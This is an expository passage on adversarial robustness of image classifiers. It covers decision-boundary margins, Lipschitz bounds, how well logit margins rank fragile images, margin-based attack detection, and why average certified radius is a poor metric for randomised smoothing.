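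Margin estimates from one attack can be checked against the results of another. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated maximum-norm margins with FAB, an attack that looks for the shortest successful perturbation. They compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks and 0.5 for CIFAR-100 networks. This supports the estimates around 8/255 but would not reveal errors in much larger margins.

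### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

A lower bound requires a limit on how quickly the logits can change. Suppose the logit vector f(x) has Lipschitz constant L, so a perturbation δ changes it by at most L‖δ‖ in Euclidean length. Let k be the predicted class, j any other class, and q(x) the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

The difference f_k − f_j is the dot product of f with a vector that has 1 in position k, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the perturbation changes the difference by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The difference starts at q(x) or more. Class j therefore cannot overtake class k if

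‖δ‖ < q(x)/(√2·L).

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) credits a bound of this kind to Tsuzuku and colleagues. It notes that computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, and that the usual substitute, the product of the layers' spectral norms, can be arbitrarily loose.

A network with two inputs and two layers shows how this happens. The first layer multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, with ReLU units after each layer. Positive inputs come out unchanged, so the point (3, 1) has logits 3 and 1 and a gap of 2. The nearest boundary point is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41. The network's true Lipschitz constant is 1, which gives a lower bound of 2/√2 = 1.41, equal to the actual distance. But each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so replacing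 the true constant with the product of the norms, 100, lowers the bound to 0.014. Stacking three copies of this network doesn't change the logits or the boundary, but it raises the product to a million and lowers the bound to 0.0000014.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a loose bound, because it depends on the steepest slope anywhere in input space. In the earlier one-input network, with score 4x for positive x and x for negative x, the constant is 4. At the point −1, this guarantees a distance of only ¼, while the true distance is 1. The slope between −2 and 0 is 1, so a Lipschitz constant for that region alone would give the correct distance. Local constants are also hard to compute for large networks.

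Designers can avoid the problem by building networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by construction. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that this reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs and that numerical bounds for standard networks are vacuous.

### Distances in more than one direction

The attacks that Paiton and colleagues ran on 100 CIFAR-10 images also show how the distance to the boundary depends on direction. The researchers first searched for the shortest successful perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. The table gives the share of images whose Euclidean distance to the boundary exceeded a given length. These shares are the paper's accuracies divided by each network's ordinary test accuracy.

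| Length | Standard, closest direction | Standard, second direction | Adversarial, closest direction | Adversarial, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 5% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The median distance to the decision boundary in the closest direction is a little over 0.1 for the standard network and between 0.5 and 1 for the network adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 0.5. The attacks give upper bounds, so the true distances could be smaller.

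In the standard network, the boundary was close in many directions. Even in the tenth perpendicular direction, it was within 0.25 for 89% of the images. In the adversarially trained network, it was within 0.5 for 28% of the images in the closest direction but only 7% in the second. The flatter boundaries of adversarially trained networks could explain this drop, because a direction perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to a flat boundary.

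The margin measures only the distance to the nearest decision boundary, so two images with the same margin can differ in how much of their surroundings the network misclassifies. This difference doesn't matter against an attacker who always finds the shortest perturbation, but it could matter against weaker attacks or random noise.

### The logit margin as a substitute

Finding the shortest perturbation takes many evaluations of the network, while computing a logit margin takes one. Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the logit margin can identify fragile images, which lie within a chosen distance ε of the boundary. An image can be fragile whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

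They call a network margin-consistent if the two quantities rank all inputs in the same order:

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when q(x₁) ≤ q(x₂),

where d is the distance to the boundary and q is the logit margin. The quantities don't need to be proportional.

Their theorem states that the logit margin can perfectly separate fragile from robust inputs at every ε if and only if the network is margin-consistent. To prove the "if" part, take any finite set of inputs and set the threshold at the logit margin of the fragile input furthest from the boundary. This works because every other fragile input has a logit margin no larger than the threshold, and every robust input has a larger one.

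For the "only if" part, suppose two inputs have one order by distance to the boundary and the opposite order by logit margin. One is 0.02 from the boundary with a logit margin of 3, and the other is 0.05 away with a logit margin of 2. At ε = 0.03, only the first is fragile. But any threshold high enough to flag a logit margin of 3 also flags one of 2, so no threshold flags only the fragile input.

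The requirement is this strict because the theorem covers every ε. At a single ε, only pairs of inputs with margins on opposite sides of ε matter, so two fragile inputs can be in either order. A network that ranks inputs imperfectly can therefore still allow good detection at the ε of interest.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency, because it limits how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from the decision boundary but not how small. For example, if a binary score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, inputs at distances 1 and 2 could have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the closer input would have the larger margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in directions that lead towards the boundary. Because the last layer is linear, the logit margin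 is then roughly proportional to distance if the weight vectors of the classes are about equally far apart. In the networks they examined, distance in the input correlated with distance in these layers' features, which in turn correlated with the logit margin. These correlations are consistent with their explanation but do not prove it.

### How well the rankings agree

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, using all 10,000 test images in each data set. Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained for robustness. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs.

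On CIFAR-10, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 networks. On CIFAR-100, it was between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13. τ had no clear relationship with robust accuracy. Results were similar for ten CIFAR-10 networks in the Euclidean norm (0.66 to 0.80) and for five ImageNet networks (0.63 to 0.78), although the ImageNet tests used only 1,000 images.

The next table gives detection results for four of the CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. The AUROC is the probability that a random fragile image has a lower score than a random robust one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged when the threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

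| Network and score | τ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli and colleagues, logit margin | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13% |
| Madry and colleagues, logit margin | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23% |
| Xu and colleagues, logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues, learned score | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33% |
| MMA, logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 83% |
| MMA, learned score | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51% |

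The two exceptions are Ding and colleagues' MMA network and one by Xu and colleagues, both from methods designed to enlarge margins in input space. One of the paper's tables credits the MMA network to other researchers, but the text credits Ding and colleagues, and the network's robust accuracy of 41.4% matches the earlier AutoAttack result. Enlarging margins doesn't necessarily make the logit margin useless, since Ding and colleagues' network for the Euclidean norm had a τ of 0.66 and an AUROC of 95.9%. The problem with their maximum-norm network may also be partly due to the measured distances, because PGD had greatly overestimated its robustness. The comparison with AutoAttack doesn't settle this, because Ngnawé and colleagues report only an average over all the networks.

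For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict distance from the features that enter the last layer. They used 5,000 training images, 1,000 of them for validation, and estimated each image's distance by attack. The network's predictions, the learned scores in the table, ranked the images much better than the logit margin did. The features must therefore contain information about distance that the logit margin does not capture. Even so, both values of τ remained below those of the other 17 networks, and the correction requires thousands of attacks before its predictions can replace any.

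Margin consistency also makes it possible to estimate robust accuracy with less computation. One attacks a small random sample, finds the logit margin that best corresponds to ε, and counts the correctly classified test images whose logit margins exceed it. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for most networks. The method saves less computation than these errors suggest, because reporting the robust accuracy of the 300 images would give an average error of about 2.3 points for a network whose robust accuracy is 50%.

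All these results are for networks trained to be robust. In a standard network, almost every image is fragile at the usual perturbation sizes, so there are few robust images to distinguish from fragile ones. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that very long training could weaken the relationship between logit margin and distance to the boundary through neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a class approach a single point. The images' logit margins then become nearly equal even if their distances to the boundary differ.

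### Why logit margins cannot compare networks

Scaling up a network's last layer enlarges every logit margin without moving the decision boundary or changing how the images rank by margin. A network can therefore be margin-consistent at any scale, but one with a larger average logit margin isn't necessarily more robust than another.

The scale of logit margins varies between networks in practice. Ngnawé and colleagues found that catching 95% of the fragile images at ε = 8/255 required a threshold of 1.20 for the network by Addepalli and colleagues and 11.04 for the one by Madry and colleagues. An image with a logit margin of 5 would therefore count as robust on the first network and fragile on the second. The Madry network was also less robust, with a robust accuracy of 37% compared with 51% for the Addepalli network.

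Dividing the logit margin by the Lipschitz constant removes the effect of the logits' scale, because both the margin and the constant grow in proportion to it. But a loose estimate of the constant can hide real differences between networks.

### Using small margins to detect attacks

A small logit margin can also be a sign of an attack. The adversarial examples that Ngnawé and colleagues produced while estimating distances had margins well below the detection thresholds. However, FAB searches for points just across the boundary, so small margins were almost inevitable. An attacker who knew about the detector would use any remaining perturbation budget to move further past the boundary.

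*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* puts a limit on how much the attacker can gain this way. Suppose a perturbation of length at most ε changes the answer from class k to class j. On the original image x, f_k exceeds f_j by at least q(x). On the perturbed image x̂, f_j exceeds f_k by at least q(x̂). The difference between the two logits has therefore changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂), and it cannot have changed by more than √2·Lε, so

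q(x̂) ≤ √2·Lε − q(x).

The defender doesn't know x, but q(x) is never negative, so rejecting every input with a logit margin of √2·Lε or less catches every successful attack within the budget. These are exactly the inputs whose Lipschitz bound does not guarantee a distance greater than ε, so the detector is only as useful as the bound. In the two-input example with ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71 for L = 1, and the point with a margin of 2 passes. For L = 100, the threshold is 71, and the detector rejects it.

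For standard networks, the paper replaces L with a local estimate. Its first detector perturbs the received input until the prediction changes and measures how quickly the logit gap changes along the way. The second also moves the input in the direction that increases its logit margin and uses the resulting point as a further reference. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the budget, and 62% to 82% of the examples were both rejected and formally certified.

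These certified shares are weaker guarantees than they may appear. The certificate holds if the local estimate is at least as large as a value that depends on the original image. A defender who receives only the perturbed image cannot check this condition, although an experimenter who made the attack can.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the network's margins. At ε = 0.5, the second detector rejected 93.6% of unperturbed images on a standard CIFAR-10 network. On an adversarially trained network, it rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of attacks. The 93.6% is unsurprising given Paiton and colleagues' distances, although those come from different networks. If almost every ordinary image is within 0.5 of the boundary, being close to it is weak evidence of an attack. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 0.1, one configuration caught every attack and rejected only 3.6% of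 unperturbed images.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives lower bounds on the distance to the decision boundary without requiring a Lipschitz constant for the network. It classifies many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies only to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

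Let p be the probability that the network gives the most likely class under noise. If p exceeds one half, Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The formula describes the worst case, in which the network's boundary is a hyperplane. Moving the input a distance t straight towards a hyperplane lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which reaches one half when t = r. For a binary linear classifier the worst case is the actual case. A point at distance d from the boundary has p = Φ(d/σ), so r equals d exactly.

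For other classifiers the radius can be much smaller than the true distance. With more than two classes, one cause is that the formula treats all other classes as a single rival. Delattre and colleagues describe a version that uses the probability p₂ of the second most likely class:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If p = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.2, the simpler formula certifies nothing, but this one gives a radius of 0.36σ. However, it needs reliable estimates for several classes at once, which widens the confidence intervals. Delattre and colleagues limit this widening by grouping the unlikely classes. They also use the Lipschitz continuity of the underlying network to enlarge the certified radius, and argue that better estimates of local Lipschitz constants could narrow the remaining gap between certified and measured robustness.

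In practice p is also estimated from N noisy copies, and the certificate uses a lower confidence limit on p that is correct with probability 1 − α. Even if all N copies receive the same answer, this limit is α^(1/N), slightly below 1. With the usual N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, however far away the boundary is.

### The average certified radius

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR) over a data set, counting every misclassified point as zero. ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 13 conference papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024. Of the ten that customised their networks and claimed to be the best to date, seven based the claim on ACR alone, without achieving higher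 certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Consider a classifier that gives every input the most common label in the data. Noise never changes its answer, so p = 1 everywhere. If there are K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the points, and its ACR is at least

(σ/K)·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

which grows without limit as N increases.

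This growth is extremely slow. For ten equal classes with σ = 0.5 and the usual sampling, the constant classifier's ACR is only 0.19, while the trained CIFAR-10 networks in the paper reach between 0.56 and 0.76. To match the best network, the constant classifier would need more than 10⁵² noisy copies of each image. The theorem is therefore an objection in principle and doesn't mean that constant classifiers could beat trained networks in current comparisons.

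The constant classifier has such a high ACR because it has no decision boundary, so every point is infinitely far from a change of answer, and each mistake counts only as zero. Moving a linear classifier's boundary far away from two balanced classes leaves the signed average margin unchanged. The ACR counts negative margins as zero, so it rises until it reaches the limit set by sampling.

That limit also affects comparisons between classifiers. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that has p = 0.9 on every input, for two balanced classes with σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

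| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers by ACR reverses twice as the number of copies increases. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR, because the other classifier's ACR cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. At 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9, although it misclassifies half the inputs.

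### Easy and hard images

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) rises steeply as p approaches 1. With the usual sampling and σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Sun and colleagues point out that this increase adds as much to the ACR as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image. Raising p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. At the largest p that 100,000 copies can certify, a small gain in p adds over a thousand times as much radius as the same gain just above one half.

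This comparison measures improvement in units of probability. In units of distance, an extra 0.1 of certified radius adds the same amount to the ACR for every correctly classified image. Someone who wants a large average radius could accept that. The objection is stronger for users who need protection up to a particular size, because increasing an image's certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0 doesn't help against perturbations of length 1.

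Sun and colleagues found that training methods with higher ACR did worse on hard images than Gaussian training, the simplest method, which only adds noise to the training images. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for Gaussian training, CAT-RS (the best earlier method by ACR) and a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit ACR.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
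|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The two methods with higher ACR are less accurate at radius zero and much more accurate at radii of 1 and above. Their curves cross that of Gaussian training between 0.25 and 0.5. Differences in the gradients during training may explain this. Gradients for easy images (those with p above one half) were on average 0.45 times as large as those for hard images under Gaussian training, but 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS, so easy images had more influence on the weights under CAT-RS.

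### Leading scores without the hard images

The method in the last row changes Gaussian training in three ways. Partway through training, it permanently discards images whose p is below 0.4 or 0.5. It then samples the remaining images with larger certified radii more often. Finally, when the network classifies a noisy image correctly, the method runs a short search for noise of the same length that makes the network misclassify the image, and uses that noise instead if it finds any.

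| Noise σ | Training images kept | ACR, best earlier method | ACR, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.815 | 0.844 |

The new method clearly leads only at σ = 1.0. Over three runs at σ = 0.25, its average ACR was 0.561, slightly below the earlier best, and at σ = 0.5 it was 0.759. These results are still enough for the argument, because they show that a method which ignores up to 42% of the training images can match methods intended to make classifiers robust in general. On ImageNet, a version without the resampling step achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier improvement over Gaussian training.

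At the two lower noise levels, the lower accuracy at small radii came more from changing the noise than from discarding images. When Sun and colleagues only discarded images, accuracy at radius zero was 81.2% at σ = 0.25 and 68.4% at σ = 0.5, within 0.3 points of Gaussian training, and certified accuracy at larger radii improved. Some of the discarded images may have been too hard for the network to learn under noise, so dropping them left more capacity for the rest. Changing only the noise reduced accuracy at radius zero to 76.7% and 63.4%. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding images lowered accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

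### Reporting the whole distribution

Sun and colleagues recommend no longer using the ACR to evaluate randomised smoothing. For fixed N and α, they suggest reporting the highest certified accuracy a method achieves at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each radius. A user who has decided which perturbation size matters can then look up the method's best certified accuracy at that size.

They suggest reporting the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with a large N, when the sampling budget varies. A reader can then convert it to certified accuracy for any other budget without running the network again. For example, to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, N = 100 and α = 0.01, an image needs p of at least 0.81. Their CIFAR-10 network reaches this on 31.6% of test images, which is its expected certified accuracy.

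Under this proposal, one classifier is better than another only if, at every value of p from one half to 1, a larger share of its test images exceeds that value. Many pairs of classifiers therefore cannot be ranked. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix, another training method, at every value, but Gaussian training is the best of the three for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 and the worst at high p. The distributions are also comparable only at the same noise level, because p = 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.

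Sun and colleagues accept that methods developed with the ACR have made real progress at large radii. In the σ = 0.5 comparison, CAT-RS has a higher ACR than Gaussian training and protects much better against perturbations of length 1, but Gaussian training protects better against perturbations below 0.25.
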